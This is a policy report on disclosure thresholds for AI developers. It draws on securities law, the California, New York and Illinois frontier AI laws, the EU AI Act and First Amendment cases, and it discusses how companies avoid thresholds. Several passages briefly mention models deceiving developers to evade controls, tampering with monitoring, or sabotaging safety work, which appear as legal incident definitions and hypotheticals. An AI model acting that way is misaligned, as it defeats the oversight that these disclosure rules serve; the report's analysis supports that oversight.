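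Bunching shows that companies think a rule costs them more than it benefits them, but not whether the rule is worth having, because most of the benefits go to other people. Suppose a company can save $220,000 a year by staying under a threshold. If its auditor's report would have saved investors $500,000 a year in expected losses, the company's decision does more harm than good. If the report would have saved them only $50,000, the company has avoided a waste of money. The company stays under the threshold in both cases, so the graph of company floats looks the same.

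For the same reason, companies' voluntary choices are a poor guide. Fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies paid for an auditor's report on their controls in 2024. The SEC says this suggests that most of them thought the report wasn't worth the cost, but cautions that they may have ignored benefits to others, such as greater public confidence in company accounts. Managers may also have their own reasons to avoid an auditor's scrutiny.

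Between 2021 and 2024, 42 percent of companies in the lowest tier said their internal controls were ineffective, compared with 5 percent in the highest. By itself, this difference proves little about what the reports achieve, because the lowest tier is full of young companies with small finance departments. Better evidence comes from a 2011 study in which SEC staff concluded that auditors' tests had generally revealed weaknesses that managers had not disclosed.

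Jennifer McCallen and three co-authors, however, examined companies that the SEC exempted in 2020 because their revenue was below $100 million. Far fewer of these companies then paid for an auditor's report on their controls, but the study found no significant decline in the quality of their accounts or controls compared with companies that still had to pay for one. Perhaps auditors had become better at checking controls during ordinary audits, or the companies kept up good habits after the requirement ended. The exempted companies had little revenue to misreport, so the result may not hold for the much larger ones in the 2026 proposal.

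The bunching studies are still useful to drafters of AI rules because they show that companies will rearrange their affairs to avoid a duty costing a few hundred thousand dollars a year if doing so costs little. A company can change its float by borrowing from a bank. An AI developer would find it harder to give up revenue to stay below a threshold, but might easily stop a training run slightly early.

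### Materiality and the largest companies

Tiers are supposed to make the largest companies disclose the most, but securities law's materiality standard works in the opposite direction. Many disclosure duties cover only material information. Under the Supreme Court's test, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have considered it significant. Investors judge significance against the size of the company, so the same fact can be material for a small company and immaterial for a large one.

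Georgiev's 2017 article *Too Big to Disclose* examines how a company's size affects what it has to disclose. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an amount below 5 percent of profit may be immaterial, though they also have to consider the circumstances. For a company with $10 million in profit, 5 percent is $500,000. For a company with $100 billion in profit, it is $5 billion. The larger company could therefore lose $1 billion on a failed product and perhaps not have to describe it, while the smaller one would have to explain the loss of equipment worth just over $500,000.

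Google bought YouTube in 2006, but its parent company did not publish the site's advertising revenue until February 2020. By then YouTube was earning about $15 billion a year from advertisements, more than the total revenue of most listed companies. Competitors, advertisers and legislators, as well as shareholders, had an obvious interest in the figure long before that.

Suppose an AI model gives dangerous medical advice to 10,000 people and the developer pays $20 million to settle their claims. A developer with $40 million in revenue would certainly have to tell its investors. For Anthropic, the same payment would have been about two and a half hours of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, even though the harm to patients would have been the same.

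Absolute amounts avoid this, and securities law already uses one for deals between a company and its directors, executives or their relatives. Most companies must disclose any such deal in which the insider has a material interest if it exceeds a fixed $120,000. For smaller reporting companies, the threshold is $120,000 or 1 percent of total assets, whichever is lower, so a company with $5 million in assets must disclose such deals above $50,000. The SEC's proposal would apply the $120,000 threshold to all companies.

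An AI disclosure rule should likewise define a reportable incident by the number of people hurt or the amount of damage, regardless of the developer's size. New York's definition of catastrophic risk already does this. The point may soon matter more for securities law too. Perry and colleagues quote Atkins as saying that materiality will be the "north star" of his next reforms of company disclosure.

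### What Anthropic told investors

Despite these limits, securities law has produced some of the most detailed public information about how a leading AI developer works. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Infobae reported that, according to the filing, Claude models wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line.

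Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models. Readers could therefore learn that Anthropic thought its research had sped up, or was about to, by enough to trigger its own safety rules.

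Fortune also found in the documents that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A trust whose members may not directly hold the company's stock elects most of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. These voting arrangements are a good starting point for working out who could order a halt to a training run.

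Investors want to know how much of a developer's code AI writes and how much computing power the developer has promised to buy, because both affect future profits. The state AI laws do not require developers to disclose either. What a company says in the filing for a public offering is more reliable than its blog posts, since people who buy shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

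But a filing for investors leaves out much that a safety regulator would want. The evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A developer that stays private does not have to make such a filing, however capable its models are.

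Future disclosures may also be thinner. Anthropic's revenue is far too high for the relief Congress gave emerging growth companies, so under the present rules it could reach the top tier about a year after listing. Under the SEC's proposal, it would stay in the lower tier for at least its first five years as a public company, whatever its float. It would not need an auditor's report on its internal controls, and could omit the discussion of its main risks from its annual and quarterly reports. Cleary notes that most companies with this exemption publish their risks anyway, and Anthropic probably would too.

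## Deciding what each tier must disclose, and to whom

Anthropic wrote its securities filing for investors, who want to know where its profits will come from. A patient who asks a chatbot about a medicine would rather know how often the answers are wrong, and a security official would rather know whether the next model could shut down a power grid. A drafter can decide what a tier should disclose by going back to the reason for creating that tier.

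| Reason for the tier | What the company should disclose | When | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Results of tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards and their known weaknesses | Before staff use the model, and again on release | Regulator, with a public summary |
| Reach | Number of users, types of use, error rates and incidents | Regularly after release | Public |
| Market power | Prices, use of customers' data, record of failures, plans to withdraw a model | Regularly, and before any change of terms | Customers |

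A company that meets more than one trigger would have to disclose the information required for each. Requiring the wrong information wastes money and leaves out what people need to know. If a law made the courts' transcription firm publish a safety framework on biological weapons, its staff would spend weeks on a document nobody needs, and the courts still would not know how often the software transcribes testimony incorrectly.

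### What California requires

SB 53 has been in force the longest of the state laws, and New York and Illinois copied most of it. Its text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report, which a competent employee could write in an afternoon, has to give the developer's website and contact details, along with the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

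This is very little disclosure for a duty that depends on capability. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to list the model's languages, but not reveal whether anyone had tested it for help with weapons. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside testers.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include which abilities the developer considers dangerous, how it reduces the risks, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risks from its own use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

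SB 53 lets developers decide most of what goes into their frameworks, but requires them to follow what they write. A company that promises two weeks of outside testing before every release and allows only two days has broken the law, while one that promised "appropriate testing" and allowed the same two days may not have. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one. ARI makes a related criticism, that the state laws do not guarantee adequate frameworks, and wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards that rise over time.

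Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death, bodily injury, or harm large enough to count as a catastrophe. A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of even the world's most capable model until the theft led to such harm.

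Under one part of the definition, a developer must report a model's deception even if nobody is injured. This applies when the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This part is probably the most useful, because the state can learn of the danger before a disaster.

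Employees are often the only people who know whether a company has followed its framework. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not protect staff who go to a newspaper. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

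SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, but only for large developers. The start-up would face no fine under the law even if it published no transparency report. The main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois have the same gap. A drafter could close it by extending the fine to every frontier developer, with a lower maximum for small ones.

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have punished violations much more heavily than SB 53 does. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, fines under SB 1047 could have reached 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a training run that cost $112 million, a first fine could have reached $11.2 million. SB 53 also dropped the earlier bill's requirements that developers undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down completely.

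### Where New York and Illinois differ

The biggest difference from California in New York's law is the speed of incident reports, and in Illinois's law it is the audit.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
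| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Statement of owners and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules for AI developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The starting point of a deadline can matter more than its length. In California, the 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Suppose engineers find strong signs on 1 March that a model has tampered with its monitoring, and confirm it on 22 March. In New York, the report would be due by 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 22 March and had until 6 April.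 Early reports will contain more mistakes, but all three states let developers amend them.

New York requires developers to describe "in detail" in their frameworks how they handle each topic, while California requires them only to describe their approach. New York also gave its regulator the power to write further rules. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), these could include additional reporting or publication requirements, and California's law contains no similar power. But when New York amended the version it first passed, it removed the whistleblower section, a yearly audit, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

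Large developers in New York and Illinois must also tell the state who owns them and pay a share of the regulator's costs. A private company must list everyone who holds at least 5 percent of it, or did in the past five years. A company with publicly traded shares must list only those who hold at least 50 percent. After Anthropic goes public, it might have nobody to list, because the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters but less than half the ownership. The regulators could read the clause more broadly, but a new law should explicitly require developers to disclose who holds voting control.

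Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Act, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy of it. The developer must also provide its risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make its claims about its models easier to verify.

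The audit tests whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. A developer with a weak framework could pass every year. ARI's proposal would require checks of both compliance and adequacy, but would never let a private auditor decide whether a framework was adequate.

The state may also learn less from the audit than the act's drafters intended. The developer must send officials a copy of the report and give them access on request, but in both cases it may make the same redactions as in the public version. The act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public-records requests, but the audit clause does not require developers to hand one over. Drafters should require developers to give the regulator the full report and allow redactions only in the public copy.

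Suitable auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Developers can also forbid auditors to take notes or remove documents. These restrictions are reasonable for details of a model's weights, but an auditor who cannot keep notes will struggle to defend her conclusions a year later.

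### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act requires more work from developers than the state laws do, and more of the resulting information goes to officials than to the public. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that regulators can request, and give companies that build on the model the information they need to use it properly. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

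The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce any risks the developer finds. It must protect the model and its hardware against attack and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties apply whatever the developer's revenue, so the start-up would have to run risk tests even if it had few customers.

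A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to the harm. A company that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, and ten days for a death. Counting the theft of weights as an incident even when nobody has been hurt is a clear improvement on the American definitions. Signatories also give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They need to publish only summaries of these, and only where the summaries would help people assess or reduce the risk.

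The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times what California could collect for one violation.

Europe's approach gives the regulator more information but leaves outsiders less to check. In American states, outsiders can read a developer's framework, but officials may see little beyond what is public. A new law could combine the two by requiring developers to file a full document with the regulator and publish a version of it. The developer would write the document once and mark what it wanted to keep private.

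### What to publish and what to file in confidence

A developer should publish information that outsiders can check or act on, unless publication would help an attacker or reveal a valuable secret. Sometimes the conclusion is safe to publish but the details are not, which is why many subjects are split between the columns of this suggested division.

| Subject | Public | Regulator in confidence |
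|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Which abilities, the overall results and who ran the tests | Full results, and methods that would help an attacker |
| Security of weights | Standards the developer follows | Known weaknesses and unfinished repairs |
| Incidents | What happened and how many people it affected, once the danger has passed | First report, within days |
| Automated AI research | Summary of tests, safeguards and human oversight | Computing power used for research without people, and review rates |
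| Everyday errors | Error rates by type of use | Complaints that identify individuals |

ARI's August 2026 proposal shows how confidential filing could work for automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better ones. Covered developers would file a report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a major change. ARI borrowed both requirements from the SEC, which requires listed companies to file quarterly accounts and prompt notices of important events. Only the category on safety, evaluation and oversight would have a public summary, because ARI considers that information less commercially sensitive than the rest and more useful to the public.

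The filings would rely on figures that someone else could audit, such as the share of computing power a developer devotes to autonomous research. They would also give the proportion of the AI's work that people examine. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a developer's code in a week, and engineers check 500 of them, or 5 percent. A year later, the agents make 40,000 changes a week and the engineers still check 500. The share checked has fallen to 1.25 percent, though the promise of "human review" in the developer's safety framework might be worded exactly as before.

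ARI's proposal would penalise a developer for knowingly making false statements, but not for a truthful disclosure alone. That is sensible, because a developer that expects a fine whenever it reports bad news will look for reasons not to report it. But a truthful report should not excuse the conduct it describes, and under the proposal the regulator could still investigate whether the developer had broken its framework.

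Governments often promise to publish confidential figures only in combined form. ARI's regulator would do this every year, and California must publish yearly summaries of incident reports without naming the developers. Combining figures protects confidentiality poorly when few companies report. If three developers file and the regulator publishes their average, each can use its own figure to work out the total for the other two. A regulator could instead publish broad ranges, or wait until the figures have lost most of their commercial value.

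Redaction has a similar weakness. California, Illinois and New York allow the same redactions, but none of their laws requires an official to check them routinely. A regulator that held the full text could compare it with the published version, reject unjustified redactions and set a date for reviewing the rest. A later review is useful because secrets about research methods may be stale in two years, though instructions for making a pathogen will still be dangerous.

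### How disclosure has worked so far

No proven breach of SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months, but at least one serious allegation has. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not implemented them.

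OpenAI replied that it had complied because, in its view, the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute shows why a developer's own promises are hard to enforce. A law could require frameworks to state their conditions in terms an outsider can check, such as a score on a named test. It could also require courts to interpret ambiguous promises against the developer, as they often do against insurers with insurance policies. Either change would give developers a reason to write more clearly, though the second might also encourage them to promise less unless the law set minimum standards.

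Nobody outside government can yet judge how well incident reporting works. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the first yearly summary is not due until January 2027. A summary that listed no incidents would be hard to interpret, because the definition of an incident excludes so many events.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows what an outside reader can add. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. Readers with only that report could not have discovered this. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an understatement is not necessarily illegal.

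The public still cannot check how METR reached its own estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Publishing that evidence could help rivals go faster, which is a fair reason to withhold it from the public but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator. But SB 53 requires developers to give the state only summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and faster research is not by itself a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. California's officials might therefore know no more about the acceleration than anyone who reads METR's published version. ARI's quarterly filings would give the government much of the missing evidence.

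Anthropic also chose to give METR access. A rival that refused would not have broken any state law or had an embarrassing assessment to explain, so voluntary access can make the more open company look worse. Compulsory filings would remove that disadvantage.

### American limits on compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a disclosure law's chances of surviving a First Amendment challenge depend on which of three tests a court applies.

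Strict scrutiny is the hardest test to pass, and few laws survive it. The government must have a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. If the disclosure counts as commercial speech, a court may instead use the *Central Hudson* test, which requires a substantial government interest and a law that directly advances it without being more extensive than necessary.

The most lenient test for disclosure laws comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they could still owe court costs. Under this test, the government can require a purely factual and uncontroversial disclosure if it is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws they review under this test.

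In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the Zauderer test, a lenient standard for required disclosures of factual and uncontroversial information, to notices that California required crisis pregnancy centres to give, because abortion was a controversial topic. Lower courts have since disagreed about what "uncontroversial" means. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed a required warning about radiation from mobile phones, although scientists disagreed about the danger. But courts have rejected required cancer warnings about two chemicals because of similar scientific disagreement.

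In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law requiring social media companies to report on hate speech and similar content, because the law made them address politically charged topics in categories the state had chosen. The court suggested that California could require companies to publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies. In another case, the court blocked a law requiring online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, because it made them give opinions about harmful content. Those reports would have gone to the attorney general on request, not to the public, so keeping reports confidential doesn't by itself avoid First Amendment scrutiny.

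The first big test for AI is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The summaries cover the sources and approximate size of the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use xAI's model or a competitor's, according to an extract in Reason.

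Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the law had little to do with the kind of misleading advertisements at issue in *Zauderer*. He thought it too early to decide whether California had asked for more than it needed, and warned that xAI might still win. He also rejected xAI's trade-secret argument at this stage because, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the company had not described its supposed secrets specifically enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field.

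The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), so the March ruling still stood then and AB 2013 remained in force. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad decision for xAI could undo other disclosure laws, though a narrow one might affect only training data disclosure.

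SB 53's basic transparency report looks safer from legal challenge than its risk assessments. The report's seven facts are about the developer's own product and are hardly controversial, while risk assessments call for judgement, as the reports on children did. California could answer that a developer assessing its own model's ability to help make a weapon is not judging other people's speech. That seems a good distinction, but no court has yet accepted it.

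Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about the product instead of opinions, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A law could ask how many of 500 standard questions about medicines a chatbot answered wrongly, and who wrote the questions. Asking the developer to explain whether its chatbot spreads misinformation would be much riskier. For catastrophic risks, the law could ask which tests the developer ran, how the model scored, and which safeguards the developer applied, and leave the regulator to decide how dangerous the model is.

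Disclosure duties that match the reason for the tier should also be easier to defend under *Central Hudson*, because the government has to show that it is not asking for more than it needs. A state could easily explain why the developer of a chatbot with 50 million users should publish the chatbot's medical error rate, but it would struggle to explain why the transcription firm should publish a plan for managing biological weapons risks.

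Sponsors should also state a disclosure law's purpose in its text and be careful about promising that it will change what models output, because a challenger can cite the legislative record. xAI argued that the real purpose of AB 2013 was to root out bias, citing a passage in an official analysis of the bill. Bernal was not persuaded, partly because the passage came from a supporter's testimony and not from a legislator or the law itself.

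A drafter can also limit the damage from losing a case by including a severability clause, as SB 53 does, which tells courts to keep the rest of the law if they strike down one part. This works best if each disclosure requirement has its own clause, so that a court could remove the risk summaries, for example, and leave the incident reports and whistleblower protections in force.

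## Preventing developers and platforms from avoiding a threshold

Disclosure duties do no good if the companies they are meant for can stay below the threshold. A company can do this by changing its behavior, as some listed companies did when they borrowed money to shrink their public float. It can also operate as before but change how the regulator counts it.

Reporting a lower operation count for the same model is worse than training a smaller model to stay below 10^26 operations. The public learns less in both cases, but the smaller model is probably less dangerous because it is probably less capable, while reporting a lower count leaves the danger unchanged. The table lists five ways to change the count.

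| Way around a threshold | Has it happened? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the law does not apply | Many New York employers decided this, and nobody knows how many were right | A filed explanation |
| Presenting one product as several | Apple tried it in the EU and lost | Adding similar services together, designation |
| Reporting users just below the line | Officials reportedly doubted Telegram's figure, but nobody has proved it wrong | Averaging, access to the company's records |
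| Dividing spending among affiliates | Feared, with no documented case in AI | Adding affiliates together |
| Leaving training work out of the count | Feared, with no documented case | Counting planned training, audits |

### Deciding that the law does not apply

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for racial and gender bias. The employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools. An early draft covered most such tools, but the drafters narrowed it late in the process, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers.

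The final law covers a tool only if it "substantially assist[s]" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only the one that gave the score more weight than any other criterion would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and does not have to tell anyone what it decided.

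Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, measured what employers did in the law's first months. They trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked all the students' findings and invited the employers to correct mistakes.

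Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

This does not mean that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring tools, or may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have been looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent by email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no disclosure but cannot tell whether that is a breach, because only the company knows whether the law applies to it.

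Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the sample had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

Employers had a good reason to prefer that conclusion, because publishing a poor audit could invite a discrimination case. The audits compare how often a tool favours different groups. If it advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio is 0.8, and American officials may suspect discrimination when a ratio is lower than that. Only nine of the 386 published ratios in the study were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. The maximum penalty for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while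 losing a discrimination case could cost far more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law by early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits and about 2 percent of the Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers had erased earlier results by posting new audits at the same web address.

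The city might have found the missing audits itself, but it mostly waited for complaints from applicants, who usually cannot tell whether an employer uses a covered tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the state comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and three-quarters of them never reached the responsible department.

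Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using the tools instead. This actually changes how they hire, and it does some good if the tool was biased. But some employers may have replaced a fair tool with a biased recruiter, and no law requires employers to publish audits of their recruiters.

The state AI laws have a milder form of the same weakness. A developer privately compares its training compute and revenue with the thresholds, and if it decides it is below them, it tells nobody. An outsider who finds no safety framework on its website cannot know whether the developer is small or is breaking the law. The weakness is milder because numbers leave less room for argument than "substantially assist" does, and because few companies can afford 10^26 operations, so the regulator has only a short list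 to check.

The best remedy is to require anyone who claims to be outside the rule to file an explanation. The EU's Digital Markets Act does this by making companies that reach its thresholds notify the European Commission even if they think they should be exempt. Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser reached the thresholds in 2023, but the Commission left them out after their owners gave good reasons, according to SCL's *European Commission designates six gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act*. Apple notified the Commission about its advertising and maps services on 27 November 2025, and the Commission accepted Apple's arguments ten weeks later, according to the European Commission's *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026). The public can see that these services are exempt and who decided it, unlike with the New York employers.

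An AI law could require every developer that has used more than a tenth of the threshold amount of compute to report the size of its largest training run, its revenue and why it believes it is exempt. Developers could report this on the short form that a tiered rule would require anyway.

The drawback is paperwork for companies that have no other obligations. If 40 developers each spent $5,000 on the filing, the total would be $200,000 a year, which seems cheap. If 50,000 employers each spent $200 explaining their hiring software, the total would be $10 million, so a city might require only a tick-box declaration and check a sample.

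The law should also punish false answers. Read literally, SB 53's ban on false statements does not cover statements about how much compute or revenue a developer has.

### Presenting one product as several

In August 2023, the European Commission was about to decide which of Apple's services would come under the Digital Markets Act, which counts each service's users separately. Apple told the Commission that Safari was "three distinct web browsers", according to MacRumors' *Apple Argued Safari Is Three Different Browsers to Avoid Regulation* (2023). It argued that the versions for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac were separate products that served different purposes.

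PhoneArena's *How many browsers is Safari?* reports Apple's argument that only the iPhone versions of its services had enough users to reach the threshold. The argument would have freed Safari on the iPad and the Mac from the duties, though Apple would have stayed in the top tier. The Commission rejected it, citing Apple's own advertising slogan, "Same Safari. Different device."

Apple made the same argument about its five app stores and took that one to court. The General Court of the European Union rejected it on 8 July (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026). The judges held that the test is what people use a service for, whatever device it runs on. Customers used all five stores to get apps and developers used them to supply apps, even though Apple had shown that customers visited the stores at different rates and downloaded different kinds of apps. The judges added that the Commission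 could consider everything relevant, including shared rules and a shared brand, to stop a company from getting around the Act.

The purpose test can also separate products. The Commission treated Apple's operating systems as separate services, and the court saw no contradiction, because the purpose of an operating system is to control a particular kind of device. The iPad's operating system was therefore counted separately and fell below the threshold.

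The Commission used its power of designation to deal with that. LexBlog's *When the rubber hits the digital road* (2025) recounts that the Commission opened an investigation in September 2023 into whether the iPad's operating system was an important gateway even though its numbers were below the threshold, and then designated it. The investigation took almost eight months, ending on 29 April 2024, according to a later letter from the Commission.

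Both remedies have drawbacks. Purpose is a matter of judgement, so companies will contest it, and Apple's case lasted almost three years. The lawsuit did not delay the duties, which had applied since March 2024. Designation lets a regulator cover a company that has arranged its numbers to stay below the threshold, but it makes the law less predictable for every company below the threshold. Eight months is also a long time in AI. A law could shorten the gap by requiring the company to start filing confidentially as soon as an investigation opens.

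A purpose test would be too easy to avoid in AI, because a company can offer one model as a tutor, a writing assistant and a shopping guide. So an anti-division clause should also combine the users of all the services that a company runs on the same model, counting each person once where records allow. This will sometimes count too many people. If a weather app with 60 million users has the model write one sentence a day about rain, those users would count as much as people who ask the model about their medicines. The regulator would therefore need the power to exclude trivial uses.

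### Reporting users just below the line

The messaging service Telegram reported 41 million users in the EU for the six months to February 2024, below the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. A Commission spokesman said officials were in touch with the company, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). heise online's *EU examines stricter classification of Telegram* cited a Bloomberg report that officials doubted the figure and were discussing the service's classification with Telegram. The Commission later confirmed in a written answer to the European Parliament that it had not designated Telegram and that Belgium's regulator was responsible for supervising it.

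Telegram may still have counted correctly, because private messaging does not count towards the Act's threshold. A service with 70 million users could honestly report 41 million if only that many read its public channels.

WhatsApp, which also combines private messages with public channels, exceeded the threshold. It reported 51.7 million monthly users of its Channels feature for the first half of 2025, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform under DSA*. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) announced the designation the following January. WhatsApp's own figure put it in the top tier, so self-reporting can work, at least for a company that expects regulators to look closely.

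Averaging over time is the usual defence against a company that times its count to stay under a threshold. A developer about to finish the year with $510 million in revenue would be just above the $500 million threshold in the state laws. If it delayed $20 million of work from December to January, it would report $490 million and stay in the lower tier for another year. If the threshold applied to revenue over the previous 12 months, measured at the end of every month, the developer would cross it in January as long as the rest of its business had not shrunk. A delay of a few weeks would matter even less over 36 months, the period in the FRONTIER Act.

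A long averaging period also hides real growth. A drafter could reduce this problem by averaging over a short period and checking often.

Telegram's figure of 41 million users was already a six-month average, so averaging could not have settled the doubts about the company. Officials needed to know whom it had counted. A law could require any company within 20 percent of a threshold (from 36 million users for a threshold of 45 million) to file its counting method and let the regulator inspect the records behind it. Some companies would have to pay for this extra work even though they were below the threshold. A regulator that wants proof that two visits came from one person may also push the company to track people more closely, which would reduce their privacy.

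### Dividing a company

A developer that spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research could avoid a $1 billion threshold by dividing the spending equally among three companies, if the law applied the threshold to each company separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection to their own proposal for a spending trigger, but they don't report that any developer has done it.

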